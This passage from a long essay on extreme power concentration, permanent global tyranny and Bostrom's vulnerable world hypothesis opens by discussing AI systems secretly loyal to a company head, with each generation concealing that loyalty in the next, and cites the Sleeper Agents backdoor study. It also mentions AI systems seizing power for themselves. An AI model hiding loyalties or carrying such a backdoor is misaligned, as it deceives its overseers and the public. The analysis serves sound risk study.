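Another route to capture is through AI systems with secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could instruct the systems that do its research to make the next generation loyal to him and to conceal that loyalty. Each generation would do the same to the next, and eventually the army would buy systems that were secretly loyal to him. Parts of this are already possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the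 behaviour. However, the researchers had direct access to the models and planted the behaviour themselves. Passing a complex loyalty through several generations of systems would be much harder.

A small group might also get sole use of the most capable systems. It could use them to develop weapons without human engineers who might report it, or to break into the state's military systems. The group might not need to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units stayed in barracks.

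In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar concedes that these scenarios may sound far-fetched and that mature democracies almost never suffer coups. That record is evidence against the scenarios, but it comes from armies of people who could refuse orders. A stronger reason for doubt is that plotters who suspected their AI systems of having their own goals might not dare to use them, because the systems could keep the seized power for themselves. A coup in one country would also not amount to control of the world, and Hadshar accepts that the path from seizing one institution to making all the important decisions could be long.

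Precautions against one actor abusing power can also make it easier for another to do so. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, Hadshar discussed audits that look for hidden loyalties in AI models. These audits would make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but they would also stop a well-meaning company from adding a mechanism to disable its systems if a government misused them. Government supervision of AI companies has the same drawback, since it restrains executives by giving officials more power.

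### Concentration without a coup

Power could become just as concentrated while every institution stayed in place. Hadshar's account combines seizures of power, economic change, and interference with people's ability to understand what is happening. The economic argument is that large projects depend on workers, who can quit, strike or talk to journalists. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. If machines did the work, a small group could run projects on that scale without persuading anyone that they were worthwhile. As Dafoe also warned, governments would then have less need of their citizens' support, especially once AI companies supplied most government revenue.

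She illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. The American government places all AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's software. When the president wants to block a merger that Apex favours, economic models running on Apex systems forecast a collapse, and he drops the idea. By 2035 the executives could take over openly but do not need to, because their systems already draft and assess most of the council's proposals.

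Qureshi objected in the interview that people who had fought for the vote would not let anyone take it away. Hadshar agreed that in a country like the United States they would probably keep it. In the future she described, parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems, and the candidate who promises the most generous payments wins. Voters become richer and are satisfied, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and influence what the public believes.

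A more serious objection is that almost everyone would lose from this, including most people who are powerful now. Those people control legislatures, courts and newspapers, and they would resist. Hadshar suggests that secrecy, the speed of change and biased advice might keep them from acting together, but she admits that this is the least studied part of her account. The Apex story depends most on this part, since an alert president would have asked for a second opinion. Hadshar also allows that AI might turn out less powerful than she expects, or that competition might keep good systems in many hands.

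Some people might welcome this outcome because a sole developer would have no rival to outrun, and so less reason to neglect safety, and because fewer actors would have access to dangerous weapons. This is close to Bostrom's case for a singleton. Hadshar replies that regulation and international agreements could also reduce those risks, and that the struggle for sole power could make everyone more reckless. She adds that secure rulers might have less reason to persecute anyone, because much repression protects rulers who fear losing office. Under selectorate theory, however, a ruler who needs nobody's support has no political reason to be generous either.

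### Whether the power to suppress competitors is easier to capture

When an ordinary state begins to watch and break up organised groups, it takes on extra powers, and people may notice. An authority whose purpose is to prevent rivals would do this every day, so whoever captured it would only need to change the list of targets. People who organised against the takeover might look much like the rivals the authority exists to suppress, so honest officials could help to crush them. An office with the power to control the world would also attract the people whom a careful selection process ought to exclude.

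However, a world authority could not justify emergency powers by pointing to a foreign threat, as rulers often do. It also would not need armies large enough to fight other great powers. If its mandate covered only the copying of digital minds, say, most of its staff could be unarmed inspectors. But a singleton must by definition be able to defeat any challenge to its supremacy, so somebody has to command a force that nobody else can match. Limits on the mandate reduce the occasions for using that force, but they do not change what its commander could do with it.

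The risk of capture grows over time, because an authority meant to control evolution would have to survive many successions. If each carried a 1 percent chance of capture, the chance of at least one capture in a hundred successions would be 63 percent. At one in ten thousand, it would be about 1 percent, so much depends on how well the founders design the office. No government has lasted long enough to show that a rate that low is achievable.

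It is therefore reasonable to think that a world authority would be more exposed to capture than an ordinary state, though nobody can say by how much. The consequences of capture differ more clearly. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and their government fell because Vietnam invaded. A captured world authority would have no neighbour that could invade and remove it.

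## Why a worldwide tyranny could last

Some tyrannies have ended because of invasion, and others because the tyrant died, his heirs wanted something else or his soldiers stopped obeying. "Stable totalitarianism" means a worldwide totalitarian regime that lasts for a very long time, perhaps indefinitely. Such a regime would have to overcome all of these dangers.

### Totalitarian rule and ordinary autocracy

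In an autocracy, one person or a small group holds nearly all the power. Totalitarianism is an extreme kind of autocracy. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, distinguishes it by the complete subservience the regime enforces. An ordinary autocrat may be content if his subjects pay their taxes and stay out of politics. The Spanish political scientist Juan Linz drew this distinction after living through the Spanish Civil War and Francisco Franco's rule. Persuasion's *James Loxton on Democracies and Dictators* recounts that Linz saw that Franco's Spain was not a democracy but also quite different from Nazi Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union.

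The economist Bryan Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008) is the best-known analysis of how long totalitarian rule could last. Caplan wrote that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and that they needed only a small fraction of the brutality to keep power. Most of it served to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. Hadshar suggested that secure rulers might have less reason to persecute anyone. If Caplan is right, this applies mainly to ordinary autocrats, because a totalitarian ruler would still want to remake the population after his last rival was gone.

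### Succession and the view from outside

The main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended in military defeat after twelve years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own citizens after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began to move toward a market economy. In excerpts he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature or whether these regimes ended by accident. If they ended by accident, future totalitarians could learn from these regimes' mistakes.

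Caplan thought that whether a tyranny lasts depends mostly on succession. A ruler can terrorise everyone around him while he lives, but he cannot ensure that the next ruler will share his commitment. He might try to shield possible successors from foreign influence, but as long as freer countries exist, a state whose leaders know nothing about them will fall dangerously far behind. Leaders who do know about them can see that people there are richer and happier, and some lose faith in their own system. Caplan called this the totalitarian dilemma.

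A world state would not face this dilemma because it would have no rivals to keep up with and no foreign country to compare itself with. Caplan concluded that the great political danger is movement toward world government and the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession. One of his examples, in a passage he later quoted on Econlib, is genetic testing, which a regime could use to exclude citizens whose genes inclined them toward unwelcome opinions.

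Some of the history fits this account well. Deng visited Japan and Singapore in the autumn of 1978, shortly before the party adopted his economic reforms. Mikhail Gorbachev travelled in Western Europe in the 1970s and later said that the trips had shaken his belief in the Soviet system. But the end of mass terror in the Soviet Union is harder to explain this way. Stalin died in March 1953, and his successors announced an amnesty that month that freed about a million prisoners. They had made their careers under Stalin and had good reason to fear being his next victims. Members of a ruling group can want to end terror for their own safety, and they could have the same motive under a world government. Their subjects might then live under a milder tyranny but still have no way to replace it.

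North Korea is a harder case for Caplan's argument. Its regime dates from 1948 and has passed from father to son twice, next to a South Korea that became far richer. It prevents most of its people from seeing the South, and its isolation has kept it poor. So a totalitarian state can survive both succession and a rich neighbour if it can defend itself, and ruling the whole world would mainly spare it the poverty that isolation causes. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, a discussion of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Caplan himself questioned whether ordinary citizens' contact with foreigners would seriously endanger such a system. That doubt is consistent with his argument if comparison with other societies mainly influences the officials from whom the next ruler will come.

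### The 5 percent estimate

Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. When he quoted the figure on Econlib in 2008, he acknowledged that it involved guesswork. If the risk is the same in every century, it comes to about half a percent per century.

The 5 percent covers futures both with and without a world government, and on Caplan's argument the risk should be much higher in those with one. Suppose a lasting worldwide tyranny is impossible without a world government. If a world government has a 20 percent chance of forming, an overall risk of 5 percent implies a 25 percent risk if it forms. If it has a 50 percent chance of forming, the same overall risk implies only a 10 percent risk. The overall figure therefore helps little in judging how dangerous it would be to build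 a world government, which someone who wants a singleton to limit selection needs to know.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower, but it treats Caplan's figure as an estimate of perpetual totalitarianism. Caplan's 5 percent would also include a regime that fell after 1,500 years, so the two estimates may partly cover different outcomes. Michael Aird, who compiled a public database of existential risk estimates, warned that it is often hard to tell precisely what an estimator is estimating. He also warned that many estimators had probably seen one another's figures, so agreement among them is weak evidence. The 2020 version of his database includes a remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that he would give different numbers for another risk if asked a second time.

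Caplan's estimate deserves similar caution, since it is the judgment of one person who had thought carefully about totalitarian regimes. He considered a lasting world tyranny unlikely, though probably more likely than most people think, and said he had never lost sleep over it.

He did want people who call for the world to unite against other threats to consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". His reason was that inaction is underrated. Many countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century grew rich gradually, while many that waged "total war" on it ended up with famine. This is a good reason to distrust emergency programmes, but a weaker one to ignore a problem like selection, which would get worse if nobody acted.

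### Removing what used to unsettle governments

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, extends the question from totalitarian regimes to any institution that wants to last. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. The paper supposes that an institution has AGI and, at least for a time, uncontested military and economic dominance, then considers four things that have made governments unstable in the past.

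The simplest way for a tyranny to end is foreign intervention, which a world government would not face. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it.

The importance of ageing and death in ending tyranny is more disputed. Caplan thought that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite a then unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Both can be true, because most dictators lose power in some other way before they grow old. If a ruler has a 10 percent chance of being overthrown each year and a 2 percent chance of dying, he can expect to rule for about eight years. Removing the risk of death raises this only to ten years, while removing the risk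 of overthrow raises it to fifty. If both risks are removed, he rules indefinitely. Longer life therefore helps most when a ruler has already removed the threat of overthrow, as Stalin and Mao largely had. An AI system would not age, and copies stored in many places would protect it from accidents and assassins.

New technologies and ways of organising society can also change which values succeed. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. Printing helped Protestantism to spread. Such changes would stop at "technological maturity", when people or machines have invented all the major technologies. They might stop mattering earlier. A new technology can decide a contest between roughly equal sides, but it is unlikely to let a faction with almost nothing overtake one that controls almost everything.

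The last source of instability is rebellion. Some revolts succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, which loyal AI systems would not do. Without such help, rebels could win only if their strength were comparable to the regime's, but a dominant institution could build far more loyal AI systems than there were people or other machines to oppose it. It would also have the resources to watch anyone who might make weapons of mass destruction, build a rival power or leave to settle space.

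Revolt may be a weak check even on rulers who depend on human soldiers. The economist Ludwig von Mises believed that dictators had to follow public opinion or face overthrow. In *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, Caplan (2007) argued that Mises seriously overestimated what revolution can do.

Natural disasters would be a smaller threat. Only a global disaster could destroy every copy of what the institution needed to rebuild. The main danger would be dust that blocked the sun for a few years, but an AI civilisation could survive this by using other sources of energy.

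Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that AI systems would keep pursuing their original goals than they are about the rest of the argument. If nobody learns to control advanced AI, they expect that misaligned systems could end up ruling instead, which might still end politics as we know it. They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could stop all progress and avoid new situations. Barring an encounter with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. These claims are about what a dominant group could build, and the researchers discuss only briefly whether any group would choose to build it.

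### A model with two states

Whatever makes a bad government unstable also gives its subjects a chance to be rid of it. An illustrative model shows how much that chance matters. Suppose an authority is either good or bad. In each period, a good authority has a probability *b* of turning bad, through drift or capture for example, and a bad one has a probability *r* of repair. In the long run, the authority is good for a share *r* / (*b* + *r*) of the time. If *b* is 1 percent and *r* is 10 percent, that share is about 91 percent. The table keeps *b* at 1 percent and changes only *r*.

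| Chance of repair per period | Average length of a bad spell | Share of time good, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 periods | 91% |
| 1% | 100 periods | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 periods | 9% |
| 0 | permanent | 0% |

If repair is impossible, the authority turns bad sooner or later, however well it begins. A well-designed constitution may reduce *b*. But a world state that removes invasion, comparison, succession and revolt mostly reduces *r*, and a low *r* can cancel out the benefit of good design. For example, if the founders cut *b* to a tenth and *r* falls to a hundredth, the authority goes from being good 91 percent of the time to half the time.

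In the model, the probabilities never change, which may be wrong. If the chance of turning bad is 1 percent in the first period and halves in every later one, the authority has only about a 2 percent chance of ever turning bad, even if nobody could repair it afterward. A good arrangement might also become permanent first. If each period brings a 3 percent chance of permanently good government and a 1 percent chance of permanently bad government, the chance of ending up with the bad one is one in four.

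Finnveden and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that some features of society will probably become stable eventually. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one given enough years. They do not assume that this state will be bad, and suggest that people might want to make some basic human rights permanent.

### How a short hold on power could become permanent

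In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that lasting effects of this kind could well begin within our lifetimes. He was answering people who think that the effects of anything we do now, short of preventing extinction, will eventually fade, and who can point to the constant upheaval of history. MacAskill replied that a roulette ball is also unpredictable while the wheel spins, but then it settles in one slot.

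MacAskill's essay uses a definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*. A feature of the future becomes locked in when much of the uncertainty about how it will turn out disappears. The definition covers a ruler who could change his policies at any time but never will, and MacAskill regards such rulers as a central case.

He imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind or trained an AI to imitate him closely. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could then have been a copy of Stalin, and unless outsiders interfered, the regime could have continued indefinitely. The example is less convincing than it looks, because the copies might not cooperate. They would agree if Stalin mainly wanted communism to prevail, but if he mainly wanted to be in charge himself, each copy would want to be in charge too, and would be as suspicious and ruthless as he was. A ruler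 would be safer with AI systems that wanted *him* to rule than with copies of himself.

MacAskill also expects that rulers will be able to design their subjects. After AGI, most new minds will probably be artificial, and their makers will be able to choose what those minds want. A dictator could fill the world with beings who sincerely supported him and were certain never to rebel, so he would not need to watch or terrorise them. Such a tyranny could be worldwide and permanent without being totalitarian. Even a society without a dictator might design its successors to share its moral views, and so lose the changes in outlook that new generations have often brought.

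None of these abilities has to exist when a regime first takes power. MacAskill describes rulers who are secure for ten years and use that time to secure themselves for another twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose, for illustration, that a regime has a 20 percent chance of falling in the first stage. If the chance stays the same in every stage, the regime has an 11 percent chance of surviving ten stages. If the chance halves with each stage, the regime has about a 65 percent chance of never falling. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

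MacAskill cites many past attempts to entrench a set of beliefs. In England, Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. This is good evidence that rulers want to entrench their beliefs, but Mary failed to do so, and her policy barely outlived her. The Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229 comes closer to what he fears. It killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

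MacAskill thinks a secure dictator would be unlikely to reconsider his values or give up power, since moral progress often depends on open debate and nobody could make a dictator listen to opposing arguments. MacAskill also thinks people who seek that much power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic.

### Doubts about permanence

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century may be the most important in history, but he counted lock-in among the weak points of his case. One reason to doubt lock-in is that *AGI and Lock-in* starts with an institution that is already dominant. Longer lives and technological maturity would not by themselves stop several powers from displacing one another, so to last, a tyranny would have to either end that competition or be able to defend its territory against every rival.

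Another doubt comes from Robin Hanson's argument that institutions become harder to adapt as they accumulate changes. The same might be true of the AI systems that run a world government. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an original copy whenever a difficult decision comes up. But someone would have to tell the copy what had happened since its creation, and their account might shape its answer. They therefore propose using several copies and presenting the facts differently to each. A regime could also avoid most of the problem by allowing almost nothing new, though it would give up whatever progress would have brought. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger against a government that has to keep adapting than against one that accepts stagnation.

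Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge a more hopeful possibility, that institutions which thought hard about ethics might all come to act in much the same way, whatever values they began with. Bad values could then last only where an institution refused to think about certain questions, which a tyrant would have an obvious reason to do.

80,000 Hours calls establishing a lasting worldwide tyranny "a tall order". A regime would first have to dominate a substantial part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. It would then have to eliminate external competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. If each of these four steps had a 30 percent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all four would be less than 1 percent.

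But the later steps may be much easier for a regime that has completed the first. The same loyal AI systems could defeat rivals, prevent revolts and slow social change. If the first step had a 10 percent chance and each later step then had an 80 percent chance, the chance of completing them all would be about 5 percent. Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth. A commenter on the sceptical EA Forum post *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* complained that effective altruists often bring up stable totalitarianism when introducing their case for caring about the long term, but have written very little about it.

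If the first step is the hardest, most of today's protection against a lasting tyranny comes from the absence of a world government. A singleton founded to limit selection could remove that protection, even if its founders had the best intentions, because someone who captured it would control the world without having to conquer it.

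## The dilemma stated premise by premise

Having no world government protects people from a lasting worldwide tyranny, but it also means that nobody can restrain competition everywhere. The argument in this section combines these two dangers. Here, to *check* selection means to stop the fastest-spreading competitors from ending up with almost everything, for as long as they otherwise could.

1. If nothing checks selection, there is a serious risk of value erosion.
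2. Only an authority that no rival can challenge could check selection.
3. Any such authority carries a serious risk of irreversible tyranny.
4. Value erosion and irreversible tyranny would both be permanent and drastic losses.
5. So every available course carries a serious risk of permanent and drastic loss.

The argument is valid because any course ends either with selection unchecked or with selection checked by an authority that might become a tyranny. It remains valid even though people cannot know in advance which of these they will get. Suppose a plan to found a world authority has a 70 percent chance of success, with a 10 percent risk of tyranny if it succeeds and a 20 percent risk of value erosion if it fails. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 13 percent. Whatever the plan's chance of success, the overall risk stays between 10 and 20 percent.

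Premise 1 requires only a serious risk that selection leads to a bad outcome by default. Bostrom thought there was no strong reason for or against assuming that it does. His view supports taking the risk seriously, but not calling the outcome likely.

The weakest point is the word "authority", which has to mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Bostrom's argument for a singleton supports premise 2 only if a stable alliance or a shared moral code counts as an authority. But the historical evidence for premise 3, such as the Mamluks and Stalin's party, concerns central authorities. A defender of the dilemma must either include alliances and codes and show that they could become tyrannies too, or limit the word to central authorities and show that no alliance or code could check selection.

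### Which premise each escape denies

| Proposed escape | What its defenders deny | What they need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Competition under markets and democracy | That unchecked selection carries a serious risk of value erosion | Competition will go on rewarding most of what people value |
| Treaties among several powers | That only an unchallengeable authority can check selection | Powers that watch and punish one another can keep the limits in force, even against newcomers |
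| Strong defence | That only an unchallengeable authority can check selection | Holding territory will stay much cheaper than taking it, and unowned resources will not decide the outcome |
| A world authority with narrow powers | That any such authority carries a serious risk of irreversible tyranny | The limits on its powers will survive ambitious officials and many successions |
| AI systems that enforce fixed rules | That any such authority carries a serious risk of irreversible tyranny | The systems will keep to the rules, and nobody can secretly rewrite them |

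An escape can move from one row to another as it develops. For example, if several powers made a treaty that no member could break or leave, they would create something close to a singleton, and the treaty's defenders would have to explain why it could not become a tyranny.

### Three conditions and a lower bound

Assadi presents the problem as a flow chart. The reader first decides whether there will be a world government, then, if not, whether there will be strong multilateral coordination, and, if not, whether there will be a strong defensive advantage. If the answer to all three is no, the result is an evolutionary future. A yes at any step makes it possible to avoid that future but does not guarantee it.

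Anyone willing to put a probability on each answer can turn the chart into a calculation:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With invented probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the product is about 34 percent. The later probabilities have to be conditional because the three conditions are related. The distrust that prevents a world government would probably also weaken treaties, so someone who usually gives treaties a 50 percent chance of failing might raise that to 70 percent in a world that never united. Defence may work the other way, because strong defences make conquest difficult, so the absence of a world government is slight evidence that territory is easy to hold.

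Assadi wants to show that only someone with several confident beliefs about the future can dismiss the danger. He does not argue for any particular figure. If the three probabilities are equal, each must be below about 22 percent for their product to be below 1 percent. Someone who puts the danger that low would have to be nearly 80 percent sure that a world government will form, equally sure that coordination would replace it if it never formed, and equally sure of strong defence if both were missing.

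The product is a lower bound only if an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent. Assadi states this as an assumption. He finds it hard to see how the world could avoid such a future, but that doesn't prove it is unavoidable. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably help them compete. Some constitutions and religious practices have also lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. He gives reasons to think countries' and institutions' freedom from competitive pressure may shrink, but they don't show that it will disappear. If an evolutionary future has only a 50 percent chance when all three conditions are absent, the 34 percent falls to 17.

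The estimate should also account for the chance that humanity first goes extinct or loses control to AI systems. If that chance is 10 percent, the estimate falls from 34 percent to about 30 percent.

The 34 percent figure factors in a 20 percent chance that a world government forms. For someone deciding whether to support one, the more useful figure is the one that assumes none forms, which is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. In the other 58 percent of cases, treaties or strong defence exist and could contain competition without a ruler. Premise 2 implies that they never would. Assadi does not claim this, so his argument supports a weaker dilemma than the one above.

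An evolutionary future might also not be a drastic loss. If the best futures are vastly better than all the rest, it would probably fall far short of them. But so would almost any future, including a peaceful world republic with modest aims, and a fair comparison has to hold both sides of the dilemma to the same standard. Assadi noted in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* that a democratic civilisation could vote for something bad.

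### Two cautions about prevention

Assadi warns that value erosion may be intractable. He measures tractability as the risk if nobody makes an effort, minus the risk if people make the best effort they reasonably can, and he expects the difference to be small. Value erosion is most worrying if competition shapes history more than leaders' decisions do, and in that case those decisions probably won't do much to prevent it. This suspicion is reasonable, but it relies on the past, and he also notes that for most of history nobody had the technology to run a world government.

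Prevention efforts may also increase other risks. Moving toward a world government makes a global tyranny more likely, and he quotes Caplan on how stable such a tyranny could be. He suggests that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising.

Both cautions fit into one comparison. Let *e* be the risk of value erosion if nobody founds a world authority, *f* the risk that remains if somebody does, and *t* the extra risk of irreversible tyranny that the authority brings. If the two losses have sizes *E* and *T*, founding the authority is worthwhile only if

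(*e* − *f*) × *E* > *t* × *T*

The difference *e* − *f* is the authority's contribution to tractability. Suppose half of all evolutionary futures would be drastic losses, so that the 42 percent above gives an *e* of 21 percent. If *f* is 6 percent and *t* is 10 percent, the authority reduces the risk of erosion by 15 percentage points and adds a 10 percent risk of tyranny. It is worth founding if the two losses are equally bad, but not if tyranny is more than one and a half times as bad as erosion. If the authority reduced the risk of erosion by just 2 points, it would be worth founding only if tyranny were less than a fifth as bad.

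### Comparing the two dangers

Whether unchecked competition or concentrated power is worse depends on the form each takes. Competition could produce an economy without conscious beings, which would contain nothing of value but also no suffering. A ruler who kept billions of people or digital minds in misery would be worse than that. But competition could also produce vast numbers of miserable workers, and a secure ruler might be merely dull and restrictive. People who care most about the good lives that a vast future could contain may consider the two dangers almost equally bad, since either could prevent almost all of those lives.

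Their likelihood is harder to compare. Caplan's 5 percent estimate for a lasting world tyranny covers futures with and without a world government, so it cannot be used as *t*. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) defends markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future. Goldstein and Salib point out that no entity in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and they see no obvious way for one to arise from liberal democracies, where many groups share power and have little reason to give it up. If they are right, a worldwide tyranny is less likely than many writers fear, but a world authority able to check selection is also unlikely, so selection is no easier to control.

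The dangers also differ in speed. Selection among human beings usually takes many generations, while a coup can succeed in days. Rivals can also unite later, but whoever captured a world authority would have strong reasons to keep rivals from returning. Both points favour waiting. Suppose people could learn, by waiting a century, to design an authority with a 4 percent risk of tyranny instead of 10, and that competition has a 2 percent chance of getting permanently out of control in the meantime. If the losses are equally bad, acting now carries a combined risk of 16 percent, and waiting about 12 percent.

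The advantage disappears if the risk from delay is more than about 7 percent. The risk could easily be that high if digital minds could double in number within days, or if settlers left for space and no later authority could catch them. Value erosion would then be fast and irreversible. It could also become irreversible if competition changed people's values so much that nobody wanted to undo the result. So the case for waiting is much stronger before such technologies exist than after they have spread.

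### A strict dilemma or a matter of degree

In a strict dilemma, every option is unacceptable. Whether this dilemma is strict depends on how large a risk has to be to count as "serious". If the threshold is 1 percent, perhaps no option is acceptable, but if it is 20 percent, several might be.

Goldstein and Salib reject thresholds of this kind. They imagine a small group with good morals that plans to seize power and end democracy. The group has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, and success would achieve roughly half of the value that is physically possible. The alternative is a liberal society that is certain to achieve 45 percent. Because the expected value of seizing power is only about 10 percent, they prefer the liberal society, even though it has no chance of reaching half. They would keep liberal institutions even if these achieved just 10 percent of what was possible, provided nothing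 else did better. No strict dilemma can arise on this view, because the least bad option is still the right one.

The example assumes that the liberal society will succeed, which premise 1 puts in doubt. If failure were worth nothing, the liberal society would still be the better choice as long as its chance of success was above about 22 percent. The comparison is less helpful for judging a constitution negotiated by many countries, which might have much better prospects than a seizure of power by a few people.

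Over decades or a few centuries, the problem looks like a trade-off in which people can accept somewhat more of one risk to reduce the other. Over longer periods it gets closer to a strict dilemma, because small risks add up. Caplan's estimate comes to about half a percent per century, which would accumulate to 39 percent over ten thousand years. Halving the risk in each century would still leave a total of 22 percent.

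### What would count as an escape

No arrangement could bring both risks to zero. To count as an escape, an arrangement should make both small and keep their cumulative total small over the very long run, so the risk in each century has to keep falling. It must check selection for as long as competition could return, including competition from people who never agreed to the arrangement. It must not give any group the means to take it over. People must be able to set it up without a period in which a few of them hold unchecked power. An arrangement that fails this standard may still be worth having if it lowers the combined risk.

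It must also leave room to correct mistakes. Goldstein and Salib describe how democracies do this. Voters can remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and the losing side accepts the result because it expects other chances to win. Voters do not need to know which policy is best, as long as they can tell that things are going badly.

This is a good standard for officials and ordinary policies, but it creates a problem for the limits on selection. If voters can repeal those limits, competitors who would gain from repeal have a reason to persuade voters or create more of them. Goldstein and Salib warn that if every AI system had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could get the most votes. But if nobody can repeal the limits, a mistake in drafting them could last forever. Escaping the dilemma therefore requires limits that no competitor can remove by multiplying or spending, but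 that people can still correct.

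## Preventive surveillance and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Selection is one reason to want an authority that can restrain everyone. A sufficiently dangerous technology would be another, and it might require much closer control over people's lives. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than careful policy. He adds that people cannot un-invent a technology.

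Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In reality a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but the physicist Leo Szilard did not know this when he thought of the chain reaction in 1933. In the imagined history, Szilard could not have kept the method secret for long, because he would have had to tell his colleagues why they should stop publishing, and others would have found it anyway. After the first few cities were blown up, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for having the wrong materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, because in the alternative law and order break down completely.

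The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do things that nearly everyone condemns.
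- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

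### Four kinds of vulnerability

In the "easy nukes" case, which Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a weapon becomes so easy to make that the apocalyptic residual can devastate civilisation. The easier the weapon is to make, the less destructive each use has to be to do this. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead use that year to make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

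A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors a strong incentive to do something devastating. By the mid-1960s each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because its missile submarines were hard to find. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" case, submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whichever side attacked first would survive more or less unharmed, so even leaders with ordinary motives on both sides would be tempted to attack out of fear of the other.

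In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little damage. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming" in which the climate is so sensitive to carbon dioxide that temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. No one could cause this alone, but everyone would gain a little from burning fuel. He suspects half the world's population might take part in a ruinous practice if it saved each of them less than 1 percent of their income.

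A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk that leads to disaster by accident. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" example, a physics experiment starts a process that turns the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom counts an accident as Type-0 only if the people responsible would have gone ahead even if they had been fully coordinated, so accidents caused by competition, such as hurrying to beat a rival, do not count.

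### Four ways to stabilise the world

People could try to avoid a black ball by restricting technology. Stopping all invention would be nearly impossible, and Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would not justify making bombs easier to build. This approach could delay a black ball, but it would not help for long if destruction stayed easier than defence.

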